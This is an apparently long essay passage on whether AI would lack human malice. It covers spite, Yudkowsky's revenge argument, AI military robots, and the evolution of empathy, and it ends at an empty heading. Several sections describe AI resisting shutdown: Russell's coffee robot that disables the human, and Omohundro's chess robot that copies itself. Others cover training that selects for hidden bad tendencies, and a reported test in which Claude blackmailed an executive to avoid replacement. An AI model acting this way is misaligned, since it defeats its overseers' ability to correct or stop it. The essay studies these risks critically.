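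Human spite mostly differs from spite in the evolutionary sense, which brings the actor no long-run gain. A man who ruins himself to ruin a neighbour may benefit later if other neighbours become afraid to cross him. He also has a motive that the wasp larva may lack. These explanations show that selection could have favoured malice in humans, but not that it did. They fit the experiments fairly well, since people mostly direct their malice at wrongdoers and rivals.

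### How much cruelty is malicious

The psychologist Roy Baumeister argued in *Evil: Inside Human Violence and Cruelty* (1997) that people greatly overestimate how much violence comes from sadism. He attributed most violence to greed and ambition, wounded pride, or idealism, and only a small share to enjoyment of cruelty. He thought people overestimate sadism because victims usually lose far more than perpetrators gain. A mugger may cripple someone for the price of a meal, and the victim, who can't see why anyone would do so much harm for so little, concludes that the mugger wanted to cause pain.

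Some terrible crimes fit this account. In 1781, the crew of the slave ship *Zong* threw more than 130 captive Africans into the sea, and the ship's owners then claimed insurance for the loss. The owners would presumably have been just as happy to sell them alive for the same money. Neglect also does a great deal of harm. American child-protection agencies record neglect in roughly three quarters of confirmed maltreatment cases and physical abuse in fewer than a fifth.

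Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments help separate obedience from malice. In one well-known version, 26 of 40 participants went up to the maximum shock when the experimenter told them to continue. In another version, participants chose the shock level themselves, and only two of 40 went beyond the point at which the learner first demanded to be let out. This suggests that most people did not secretly want to hurt him, since they had the opportunity to do so.

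Alan Fiske and Tage Rai go further in *Virtuous Violence* (2014). They argue that most violence has a moral motive, meaning that the people who commit it feel it is right or even required. Their examples include blood feuds, honour killings and the beating of disobedient children. One objection is that violent people have a strong incentive to describe their motives as moral afterwards. A moral motive also does not rule out malice, since a man in a blood feud may take revenge maliciously. In experiments that Rai, Valdesolo and Graham published in 2017, describing victims in dehumanizing terms made people more willing to harm them for money, but not more willing to harm them for moral reasons. This makes sense if people who punish for moral reasons want a victim who can understand and feel the punishment.

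Some evidence suggests that people also enjoy such punishment. In 2006, the neuroscientist Tania Singer and colleagues had 32 men and women play a money game with two actors, one of whom played fairly and one unfairly, then scanned the participants' brains while the actors received painful shocks. When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed activity in brain areas that also respond to one's own pain. When the unfair player was in pain, the men showed much less of this activity. They also showed more activity in an area associated with reward, particularly those who said they wanted revenge. The women showed no comparable change, though the researchers cautioned that physical punishment might have suited men's ideas of revenge better. Such brain activity is only indirect evidence of pleasure, but people also report the pleasure. In *Non-Sadistic Pleasure from Pain?*, 604 people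 read about wrongdoers in pain, and those with higher everyday sadism scores said they enjoyed it more. Enjoying a wrongdoer's punishment may therefore have something in common with ordinary cruelty.

People who commit the same crime can also have different motives. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 men who shot at least 38,000 Jews in occupied Poland. He found that a core of men became eager to kill and volunteered for it, a larger group killed when ordered but did not seek out chances to kill, and fewer than a fifth refused or avoided it. Browning attributed much of the killing to conformity and deference to authority. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records, replied in 1996 that the men killed willingly because they hated Jews.

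## The argument that an AI would have no malice by default

The men of that police battalion brought human motives to the killing, whether the main one was hatred or a wish not to look weak in front of their comrades. An AI does not inherit such motives from ancestors. The argument that it would therefore lack malice has four steps:

1. Human malice depends on complex mental machinery that natural selection built.
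2. Complex machinery does not appear unless some process builds it.
3. Nothing in the making of an AI builds machinery for malice, unless someone sets out to do so.
4. Therefore an AI has no malice by default.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) contains the most detailed defence. It is a book-length plan for a benevolent AI, which Yudkowsky wrote years before he became known for his pessimism. He imagined a program that its makers design largely by hand and that later improves its own code. His main example is revenge, which he used to represent all the motives that people wrongly expect a machine to share.

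### Punching an AI in the nose

A human who is punched in the nose is likely to punch back. Adrenaline flows and the hands form fists before the person has thought about anything. Yudkowsky argues that if someone punched a young AI with little experience of people, its attention would shift to the unexpected bad event, but no other reaction would follow automatically. It might conclude that it should avoid standing in that spot next time.

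Before hitting back could occur to it as a sensible plan, the AI would have to work out several things:

- Somebody aimed the fist, so moving to another spot won't help, because the next punch will follow.
- The attacker wanted to cause damage, and did not cause it in the course of doing something else.
- The attacker wanted to damage the AI in particular.
- The two of them are now opponents, much like players on opposite sides of a chessboard.
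- Hitting back can change what people do later, because people are less likely to attack someone who retaliates.

Identifying the target of an attack is harder than it seems. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to manage a city's traffic well. A man who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI can tell that this will make congestion worse, but it has no reason to guess that the man was attacking the AI rather than the memory or the traffic, because the distinction between itself and everything else has no special importance in its plans.

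Even an AI that understood all this would usually find hitting back a poor choice, because a crowd that saw a machine punch a human would probably want to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should dodge or ask its programmers for help. He adds that a programmer could punch the attacker instead, which would deter people just as well.

Humans skip this reasoning because natural selection gave them an urge to retaliate. The urge has many parts, including some that keep the response in proportion, so people usually answer a punch with a punch and not a bullet. Yudkowsky wrote that such mechanisms do not "materialize spontaneously in source code". An AI might still retaliate, but only as a subgoal, when it expected retaliation to help it achieve another goal. If the attacker moved abroad and nobody else had seen the punch, the AI would stop trying to retaliate.

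A more mature AI could rewrite itself to retaliate by reflex, but Yudkowsky thought it would almost certainly choose not to. Brain cells work at about 200 steps a second, so a human has no time to reason through the case for revenge before a punch lands, but an AI on a processor that runs at two billion steps a second would have plenty. He guessed that a reflex would speed up the AI's response by between 0.01% and 1%. But the AI would then sometimes retaliate even when this damaged its other goals.

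That calculation leaves out how a reflex would affect other people's decisions. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) describes an exception that he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might gain by adding a desire for retribution to its own goals and letting its rivals see this. Suppose a rival can gain 2 by attacking an AI, hitting back would make the AI lose 1 and the rival lose 5, and the two will never meet again. After the attack, an AI that gives the rival's losses no weight has no reason to hit back, so a rival who knows this will attack. An AI with *a* = −0.5 counts the rival's loss as a gain of 2.5, so hitting back leaves it 1.5 better off. A rival who knows this will leave the AI alone, because attacking would leave the rival 3 worse off overall.

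In this case, an AI with no evolutionary past acquires real malice by calculation. The malice protects it only if rivals can check what it wants, since any AI could pretend to be vengeful. An AI that let others inspect its code might prove its intentions better than a human can with an angry face. It might also get the same protection by having an automatic mechanism impose the penalty, without wanting anyone hurt. The exception shows that an AI's own reasoning can produce malice, though Omohundro treats it as an oddity.

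### A mind with nobody at its centre

Holding a grudge requires caring more about injuries to oneself than about injuries to others. Yudkowsky argued that this bias also evolved. Selection acts mainly on individuals, so it produced goals that refer to whoever has them, such as *my* food, *my* children and *my* rank. He described a self-centred goal system as "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". He illustrated its absence with a young AI that, when someone points at it and says "Look at that!", turns round to see what is behind it.

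Yudkowsky thought that rebellion in the science-fiction sense requires resentment, and that humans resent low status because status helped decide who got food and mates in ancestral tribes. If he is right, an unselfish AI would not be like a servant who hides his resentment and may one day rebel. Yudkowsky guaranteed only that an AI would not make speeches about humans having had their time, like the dinosaurs. He accepted that it might still try to exterminate humanity.

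He also considered whether an AI might come to favour itself through a fault in its programming. He conceded that faults that make a program value some part of itself are probably more common than faults that make it value a tadpole in a puddle. But he saw no reason why such a fault should grow into anything like human selfishness, which has many parts and limits.

This reasoning depends on nobody building the AI around a self. Companies now give their AI assistants names and characters and train them to speak in the first person. An assistant trained this way is very different from a system whose plans make no reference to itself, though the training may not make it selfish.

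The point about complexity also applies better to revenge than to malice in general. Kindness and malice require the same understanding of the other person, and they differ only in the sign of *a* in the formula for *U*. Programmers who build a benevolent AI will therefore have built most of what a malicious one needs.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a coding error that reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model on human ratings. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The model had no malice toward anyone, but if the reward had measured people's welfare, the same error would have trained a system to reduce it.

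### Dominance, and machines that might be better than people

In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun apply the argument to the drive for power and support it with evidence from animals. Orangutans and elephants are highly intelligent. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for rank because only the strongest get to mate. Male and female elephants presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain why they behave differently, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone.

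The animals are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but weaker evidence about machines, because elephants, unlike machines, evolved by natural selection. They show that selection produces the drive in some circumstances and not in others, which leaves open whether another process could also produce it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) similarly argues in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Intelligence, he says, is only the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. In a remark that Boudry quotes in Human Progress, Pinker says that we already know of one advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer: "They're called women." Boudry adds that women still want to survive and will resist anyone who tries to change their goals.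 Women can also be malicious, so the remark applies at best to conquest, not to malice.

Pinker also found it bizarre to suppose that engineers would build AI without safeguards, since they include safeguards in table saws and food processors. He expected AI to progress slowly, leaving plenty of time for corrections. Progress has been much faster than he expected, which weakens the case for his confidence in safeguards but not his distinction between intelligence and goals.

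The philosopher Eric Dietrich goes further in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, arguing that machines could be morally better than humans because they would lack our evolutionary past. He argues that stepfathers are more likely to abuse children for the same reason that a male langur monkey kills the infants of the male he has replaced, and he traces racism to competition between ancestral groups. Other researchers dispute both explanations. Dietrich thinks education can never fully remove such tendencies, and concludes that humans have a duty to build better machines and then let themselves die out.

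Dietrich thinks that leaving out the vices is not enough, however, and that a moral machine also needs sympathy. He expects this to come from what he calls the Copernican turn, in which someone who believes that they matter realizes that other people are beings like them and so matter too. Yudkowsky's AI could not reason this way, because it doesn't start from the belief that it matters. Something else would have to make a machine without selfishness care about people.

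### Harm without malice

Many researchers accept that machines will lack hatred but deny that this makes them safe. Omohundro made the case before Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, and his talk illustrates this with a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it will try to prevent that. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would want money for chess books and tutors. It might also spread copies of itself so that no single accident could stop it. Omohundro predicted that it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

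The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection directly when LeCun shared the Scientific American article online. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell described a tiny mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Let the reward be 1 and the chance that the human interferes be *ε*. If the robot is otherwise certain to succeed, its expected reward is:

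- 1 if it presses the button
- 1 − *ε* if it does not

The robot therefore presses the button whenever *ε* is above zero. Nothing in the calculation represents hatred or a wish for power. If the human goes home, *ε* falls to zero and the robot no longer has a reason to press it.

LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes. One possible safeguard in Russell's model is a penalty *h* for harming the human. The robot then presses the button only if *ε* is greater than *h*, so a small penalty is enough when interference is unlikely. Zador pointed out that killing people is risky because they may retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

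Neither side thought the harm would come from malice. They disagreed about whether designers can think of everything that needs a penalty. LeCun mentioned that several years earlier Facebook, where he worked, had stopped choosing posts to maximize clicks. Russell took this as support for his view, since capable people had given the wrong goal to a system that reached billions of users. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not.

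Boudry objects in Human Progress that no chess program resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate. That is true, but an ordinary chess program has no information about its own plug. Omohundro was describing a machine that can predict what will happen if someone unplugs it. Boudry also proposes setting the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. In Russell's model this would work, as long as the rule correctly recognizes every form of resistance.

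In Quanta Magazine, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo rejects the idea that survival could be a mere subgoal. He argues that a machine could care about surviving only if it had something like a living body that it had to keep working. He may be right about caring, but Russell's robot presses the button without caring about survival in his sense.

### Breeding and blind selection

Instrumental convergence is compatible with the argument that an AI would have no malice by default, but it shows that a lack of malice does little to make an AI safe. Dan Hendrycks's claim that AI systems already undergo natural selection challenges the argument itself, because selection might produce the mechanisms for malice that AI would otherwise lack. Boudry and Friederich respond by comparing AI systems to domestic animals. Breeders have made most dogs meek by rarely breeding those that attack people.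 Companies likewise decide which AI systems to copy and which to retire, and they mostly want systems that cooperate. This doesn't guarantee safety, since some people breed fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines.

Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments toward ruthless AI systems even if they don't want them. Boudry and Friederich reply that fierce competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines, for example, compete for passengers, who want safe flights. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich grant that, unlike aviation, AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to foresee how it might fail, and that engineers understand a neural network far less well than an aeroplane. They compare AI developers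 to plant breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

The potatoes also suggest a problem for their argument, because breeders can select only on what they observe. A breeder who gets rid of every dog that bites in front of him may end up with dogs that still bite when he is away. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its selfish motives from its developers. They reply that it would have to be selfish already to want to hide them, so selection could not have made it selfish. That is a fair reply about deliberate deception, but a bad tendency can also survive without any deception if the developers' tests happen not to reveal it.

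Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that blind selection would take over if AI systems were to "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human control. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an extreme version called Robotic Park, a walled jungle in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that builds them. Such selection would probably produce machines that resist being switched off and grab whatever they need.

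Even so, it would be more likely to produce selfishness than malice, since using resources to attack a rival rarely benefits the attacker when there are many competitors. In a park with millions of robots, one that wasted ammunition on a harmless rival would be helping the other robots.

### When training rewards spite

Developers can also create a pressure toward malice themselves, without intending to. Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce a spiteful AI:

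- **Commitment.** Spite can make an agent's threats believable, so that others give in to it. This is Shulman's point again, except that here training selects the spiteful goal and the agent need not choose it.
- **A shortcut to high scores.** If hurting other agents reliably raises an agent's score, it may come to want to hurt them.
- **Imitation.** An agent that learns from humans who retaliate even when they gain nothing may learn to do the same.
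- **Bad generalization.** An agent may learn something useful, such as punishing cheats, and extend it to cases where it does only harm.

Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are an example of the second route. If the agent gains *x*, its opponent gets −*x*, and the formula for *U* becomes:

*U* = *x* + *a* × (−*x*) = (1 − *a*)*x*

As long as *a* is below 1, the agent does best by making *x* as large as possible. An agent that cares about its opponent (*a* = 0.5), an indifferent agent (*a* = 0) and a very spiteful one (*a* = −2) will therefore all choose the same moves and get the same scores. Training on such games doesn't discourage spite, and a network might as easily learn to make its opponent lose as learn to win.

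Selecting agents by rank is worse in other kinds of game, because it can favour spite. Suppose two agents can each harvest 10 units of food, and either can give up 2 units to destroy 7 of the other's. If only one does this, it finishes with 8 and the other with 3. If both do, each finishes with 1. A developer who keeps only the winner of each pair will therefore favour saboteurs, whereas one who selects agents by their own totals will favour those that leave their neighbours alone, since sabotage always lowers an agent's own total by 2.

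Whether an agent that learns sabotage is malicious depends on what it wants. Deep Blue played a zero-sum game without malice because it represented board positions and not Kasparov's preferences. An agent that bargains with others has to represent their preferences, and could then learn to value frustrating those preferences. Macé and colleagues say they would be less concerned if research showed that networks do not learn such goals, even after long training among other agents.

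Another problem is that agents could learn to cooperate because each would respond to a single betrayal by punishing the traitor for ever. While they all cooperate, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never corrects it for being too harsh. Their vengefulness would become visible only when one of them met somebody who cheated, perhaps by accident.

Some of the remedies look easy for developers to adopt, such as scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank, or replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Macé and colleagues offer all this as reasoning about what could happen, not as evidence that it has happened. They also question how far developers could control the final goals of an AI whose training had otherwise gone wrong. But they do show that an AI could become spiteful through choices its developers made for other reasons, so the third step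 of the malice argument depends on the training method.

### A machine that has read about revenge

The AI in Yudkowsky's thought experiment knows almost nothing about people, but he expected a real AI to have read large archives of the internet and come across thousands, if not millions, of hints that humans punch back. In a footnote, he imagined a fairly stupid AI that quickly found this answer in its memories of human literature. He thought it might just as easily go for the attacker's throat, or start crying and complain that the attacker no longer loved it.

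Yudkowsky treated such hints as information. A historian can read accounts of blood feuds and learn how feuding families behave without wanting to kill anyone. An AI that used human writing only to predict people would be in the same position. Language models are different because pretraining adjusts them to continue text as its human authors did. If people in the text answer insults with threats, the model will tend to produce threats in the same situations, unless later training changes this.

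Language models are therefore the strongest challenge to the claim that nothing in the making of an AI creates the mechanisms for malice. Yudkowsky was right that complex urges do not appear by chance in code that a programmer writes. But programmers do not write the contents of a neural network, and gradient descent regularly produces complex abilities that no programmer planned.

The comparison with dogs also works differently for language models. In an account of domestication for a general audience, Boudry concedes that breeders have not completely removed the wolf's traits from the dog, which still sometimes bites and resists going to the vet. An AI with no wild ancestors would have no such traits to remove, but a language model that developers have trained to be polite has something like wild ancestors in the people who wrote its training text.

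Boudry accepts in Human Progress that language models can imitate human lying and manipulation, and that this is reason enough not to give them free access to bank accounts. But he regards this behaviour as role-play, including in a test where Anthropic's model Claude, acting as an email assistant at an invented company, blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it. In his view, the researchers had put so many hints in the story that blackmail was the obvious continuation. Even if he is wrong and the threat reflected a real goal, that goal was apparently to avoid replacement, and blackmail for that purpose is not malice.

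### Robots on the battlefield

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could fight wars more humanely than people do, though he does not claim they would be perfect. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. Arkin points out that engineers can build a robot without anger, and that it would have no friends to avenge. It would also have no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure of its target, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first.

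Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic replied in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that robots would also lack compassion, which sometimes stops soldiers from killing. They describe a frightened mother who runs toward a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could recognize her fear and the children's game, but a robot might detect two armed people and a third running toward it.

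This example raises the worries that a robot might misunderstand a situation and that it might lack compassion. Better AI can improve a robot's ability to recognize a toy gun or a mother's fear. But compassion also gives a soldier a reason to hold fire when he fully understands the situation and has permission to shoot, and getting better at reading faces would not give a robot that reason.

The 1968 massacre at My Lai supports both sides. American soldiers whose company had lost men to mines and booby traps killed several hundred unarmed Vietnamese villagers. The killing stopped partly because Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing villagers and told his crew to open fire on the Americans if they attacked. Robots in the company's place would have felt no wish for revenge. But several soldiers said they had orders to kill everyone in the village,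 and a robot in Thompson's place might not have intervened.

To prevent robots from following illegal orders, Arkin proposes a program called an ethical governor, which blocks any attack that breaks the laws of war. A robot with a reliable governor would refuse such orders more consistently than people do. Compassion is a weak safeguard by comparison, since fewer than a fifth of the men in the police battalion Browning studied refused or avoided the shootings. But whoever commands the robots can have the governor removed. *Losing Humanity* warns that a dictator could use robots to crush his own people without worrying that his troops would turn against him.

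## What empathy is, how it evolved and how much of it is inborn

People use the word "empathy" for four things: recognizing what someone feels, caring about it, sharing the feeling, and catching a feeling from someone without noticing where it came from. Each can occur without the others. A soldier who spares the frightened mother in *Losing Humanity* has to both recognize her fear and care about it.

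Emotional contagion is catching another person's feeling without distinguishing their state from one's own. For example, newborns often cry when they hear another newborn crying. They certainly can't understand why the other baby is upset, and *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* points out that they presumably can't identify that baby as the source of their distress.

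A poker player who raises the stakes after working out that an opponent is nervous has cognitive empathy without the other kinds. He doesn't feel nervous himself and doesn't wish the opponent well.

Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. Suppose a woman on a train hears a stranger sobbing. She has no idea what is wrong, but she feels wretched and moves to another carriage just to escape the feeling. Psychologists call this reaction personal distress. It is more than emotional contagion because she knows that the misery began with the stranger.

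Concern is wanting things to go well for someone else, for their own sake. A dying man who sets money aside for a grandchild not yet conceived shows concern, even though the grandchild doesn't yet have feelings that he could share or infer.

Most real cases of empathy are mixtures. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) describes Anne, whose friend Peter is furious about what he sees as unfair treatment. Anne thinks the treatment was fair, so she isn't angry, but she understands his anger and feels sorry for him. She has cognitive empathy and concern without sharing his feeling.

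Authors use conflicting names for these things. In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith used "sympathy" to mean sharing another's feelings. "Empathy" entered English only in the early twentieth century, as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*. Many psychologists now use "sympathy" to mean concern. *Empathic disequilibrium in two different measures of empathy predicts autism traits* uses the word this way, and counts sympathy and personal distress as the two forms of emotional empathy. Newen and colleagues use "empathy" to include sympathy, compassion and the helpful acts that follow from them. The claim that rats have empathy could therefore mean that they catch each other's fear or that they want each other to do well, and evidence for the first is much easier to find.

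### From mothers to neighbours

Most evolutionary accounts begin with parental care. A young mammal needs milk and warmth, and it will die if its mother ignores its cries. Mothers who found those cries upsetting and acted to stop them would have lost fewer young. A mother's relatedness to her offspring is 0.5, so by Hamilton's rule care can spread even when it reduces her own chances of reproducing again. National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail* quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who thinks the circuits behind empathy in apes, elephants and rats began with parental care. He suggests this may be why females often seem more empathic than males.

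Research on mice supports a link between parenting and comforting. The neuroscientist Weizhe Hong told UCLA Health that the same circuits drive mice to care for their young and to comfort distressed adults. According to a summary from Peking University, mice that did more parenting also groomed stressed adults more, and both behaviours used some of the same neurons in the medial preoptic area, a brain region involved in parenting. The overlap alone doesn't show which behaviour evolved first, but parenting is probably much older, because all mammal mothers feed their young, while biologists have found comforting behaviour in only a few species.

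Selection could then extend the response to other relatives. Animals can't inspect each other's genes, so they need a cue to kinship, and having grown up together is a fairly reliable one. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that rats would release a trapped stranger of their own strain, but not one of another strain unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. Rats raised from birth by mothers of another strain grew up to help strangers of the foster strain but not of their own. A readiness to help might be inborn in rats, but they seem to learn whom to help.

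Help for non-relatives can spread if it tends to be repaid. In a 2006 review, the biologist Martin Nowak gave two conditions that resemble Hamilton's rule:

- *w* × *b* > *c*, where *w* is the chance that the same two will meet again (direct reciprocity)
- *q* × *b* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that others know the helper's reputation (indirect reciprocity)

Here *b* is the benefit and *c* is the cost, as in Hamilton's rule. If helping has a cost of 1 to the helper and a benefit of 3 to the recipient, it can leave the helper better off when the chance of meeting again, or of being known for one's kindness, is above one third.

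These conditions explain helpful behaviour but not sympathy, since a clever egoist could also meet them. Robert Trivers, who developed the theory of reciprocity in 1971, suggested that selection might have produced sympathy because it leads people to help where they will get the most in return. The worse someone's plight, the more a given favour helps them and the more grateful they are likely to be. Selection might also have favoured sympathy because of its effect on reputation. An egoist will abandon a friend as soon as the friendship stops being useful, and people who can detect this will choose friends who actually care.

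Chimpanzees also have reciprocity and kinship, though. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that humans differ because our ancestors began to raise children together. A chimpanzee mother carries her baby almost constantly for months and rarely lets others hold it. In many foraging societies, a human mother hands her newborn to grandmothers, older children and neighbours. She needs their help, because raising a child to independence takes about 13 million calories, far more than a mother can gather alone.

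A chimpanzee baby can take its mother's attention for granted, but in Hrdy's account a human baby has to win the attention of several people, any of whom might put it down. Babies who were better at reading faces and moods would have received more food and care, and so would have been more likely to survive. Selection would also have favoured carers who found other people's babies appealing. Hrdy thinks that over many generations this produced apes with an unusual interest in what others think and feel.

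Judith Burkart and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2014, with groups from 15 primate species, including humans. Each animal could operate a device that gave food to its companions but not to itself. The species in which mothers get the most help with their young, such as marmosets and tamarins, were the most generous. Chimpanzees, who are much more closely related to us, gave little. This is good evidence that shared child-rearing favours generosity, but weaker evidence about cognitive empathy, since marmosets aren't known for working out what others are thinking. Hrdy answers that our ancestors already had the intelligence of apes when they began to share child-rearing.

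Emotional contagion may have evolved because it benefits the animal that catches the emotion. An animal that takes fright when its neighbour does can escape a hawk it hasn't seen. *Looking on the Bright Side of Livestock Emotions* lists better group coordination and stronger bonds among the benefits of sharing emotional states. An animal could benefit from better coordination without caring about its neighbours.

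### Why evolution might have used shared feeling

In 2002, Stephanie Preston and de Waal proposed the perception-action model to explain how empathy works. Suppose a man sees a friend shut her finger in a car door. If he is paying attention, the sight activates his brain's representations of that kind of injury, which he built up from being hurt himself. These then start some of the bodily reactions that go with the injury, so he winces and pulls back his hand unless something inhibits the reaction. All this can happen before he thinks about her.

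De Waal compared empathy to a Russian doll, with this mechanism at its centre and emotional contagion as the innermost layer. The next layer, concern and consolation, develops as an animal gets better at distinguishing itself from others. The outer layer includes taking another's perspective and giving help that fits the other's need. The man in the example would reach this outer layer by fetching ice for the finger, even though his own finger doesn't hurt.

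Newen and colleagues object that the layers don't always depend on one another. People with psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness and weak affective empathy, can be good at working out what others feel and use that knowledge to harm them. Preston and other defenders of the model, discussing narcissistic personality disorder, reply that such people can still share feelings but do so less or are less motivated to. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they rely on shared feeling to work out how to manipulate someone.

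The model also suggests why selection might have favoured shared feeling over an abstract wish to help, since selection can only modify existing brains. A gene that made a rat want other rats to do well would have to link the rat's motives to an idea of another's welfare, which rats may not have. But every rat already feels pain and fear, which interrupt what it is doing and make it act, so a gene could instead link a companion's squeals to the rat's own distress. The response would also match the severity of the injury to some extent, because worse injuries usually produce louder squeals and so stronger distress.

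De Waal also writes in National Geographic that shared feeling motivates animals to help by giving them "an emotional stake" in the other's situation, so they don't need to work out whether help will be repaid. This account of why shared feeling evolved is plausible, but nobody can test it by rerunning evolution. Selection has also produced helping that doesn't depend on shared feeling. Newen and colleagues describe helping in ants as rigid and independent of registering what the other ant feels.

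Sharing another's distress can make helping less likely, because the feeling is unpleasant and leaving is often easier than helping, as the woman on the train found. An animal may also become too upset to do anything. To be useful, a helper seems to need either to feel some of the other's distress but keep it under control, or to care about the other in a way that doesn't depend on sharing it.

### What mirror neurons do and don't explain

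In the early 1990s, researchers in Parma found brain cells in macaque monkeys that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it watched someone else do so. These mirror neurons seemed to be what a perception-action mechanism would need, and some scientists soon attributed language, imitation and empathy to them. *Susceptibility to emotional contagion for negative emotions improves detection of smile authenticity* describes a proposal that a mirror neuron system for emotions, which includes a brain region called the insula, lets people catch feelings from each other.

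Humans almost certainly have cells of this kind. In 2010, Roy Mukamel and colleagues reported recordings from 1,177 cells in 21 patients who had electrodes in their brains as part of their epilepsy treatment. Some cells responded both when patients made a movement or facial expression and when they watched someone else make it. A 1999 study described a cell in the cingulate cortex that responded to pinpricks and to the sight of the examiner being pricked.

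The role of such cells in human empathy is much less clear. Most of the evidence comes from brain scans, which show that some of the same regions become active when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. But the smallest area a typical scan can pick out contains hundreds of thousands of cells, and different cells within it could respond to the two kinds of pain. Experiments with placebo painkillers provide better evidence of a shared process. In 2015, Markus Rütgen and colleagues found that people who took a fake painkiller felt less pain and also reported less empathy for someone else's pain. This suggests that feeling pain and empathizing with it depend on some common system, though not necessarily on mirror neurons.

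In a 2022 review of research on mirror neurons and actions, Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur concluded that the brain areas involved help people distinguish between movements, such as two kinds of grip, but don't directly reveal another person's intentions. Newen and colleagues add that researchers haven't found a single brain network for empathy. Contagion, responding to another's pain and taking another's perspective seem to rely on different networks.

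The case is stronger in rats, because researchers can switch off part of a rat's brain and see what changes. Some cells in a rat's anterior cingulate cortex respond both to its own pain and to another rat's distress. When researchers reduce activity in that region, the rat shows less fear in response to another rat's fear.

### Rats that open doors

In the best-known experiment on animal helping, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason put a rat into an arena where its cagemate was shut in a narrow tube (*Helping a cagemate in need*, 2011). The free rat could open the tube by tipping the door aside, but nobody had taught it how. The pair had one session a day for 12 days. If the free rat didn't open the door in time, the experimenter opened it halfway, and the session didn't count as a success.

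Of the 30 free rats, 23 learned to open the door and did so regularly, including all six females and 17 of the 24 males. They took about a week to learn, on average, and after that they usually opened the door within minutes. In the control groups, where the tube was empty or held a toy rat, only 5 of 40 rats opened the door regularly, although 12 of the 40 had a cagemate nearby behind a screen.

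The researchers then gave nine rats a choice of two tubes, one with a cagemate inside and one with five chocolate chips. The rats opened both about equally quickly. They could have eaten all the chocolate before letting the cagemate out, but on average they ate 3.5 chips and their companions got the other 1.5. Rats that had chocolate in one tube and nothing in the other ate 4.8 chips on average.

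A rat might free a trapped cagemate only because it wants company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tried to rule this out by having the trapped rat leave its tube into a separate area, where the two couldn't touch. Nine rats continued to free their cagemates over several weeks, but gradually stopped opening empty tubes. However, these rats had already spent 12 days in the original arrangement, where freeing a cagemate did bring them company.

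Critics ran the experiment in a different order. When rats began with the separate areas, they didn't learn to open the door. Rats that had already learned to open it kept touching it even when this freed no other rat. The trapped rats often went back into the tube, which suggests that they didn't mind it much once they were used to it. The critics concluded that the free rats wanted company and that the trapped rats had at first fled the tube because it was unfamiliar.

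Later experiments have supported both sides. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first taught rats to open the door, then found that they opened it faster and more often for a cagemate than when the tube was empty. Either empathy or a desire for company could explain this. Newen and colleagues cite one experiment in which rats stopped helping when they couldn't meet the freed rat afterwards, and another in which they helped anyway. Newen and colleagues think rats have some variant of empathy, but not the full human kind. They also find it hard to see why a rat that wanted only company would share its food.

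Even a rat that doesn't want company may free another rat for its own benefit. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that rats open the door to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". If the distress is the rat's own, the rat resembles the woman on the train, except that it can't move away. The rat has concern only if it acts to end its companion's distress for the companion's sake.

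### Comforting voles and costly levers

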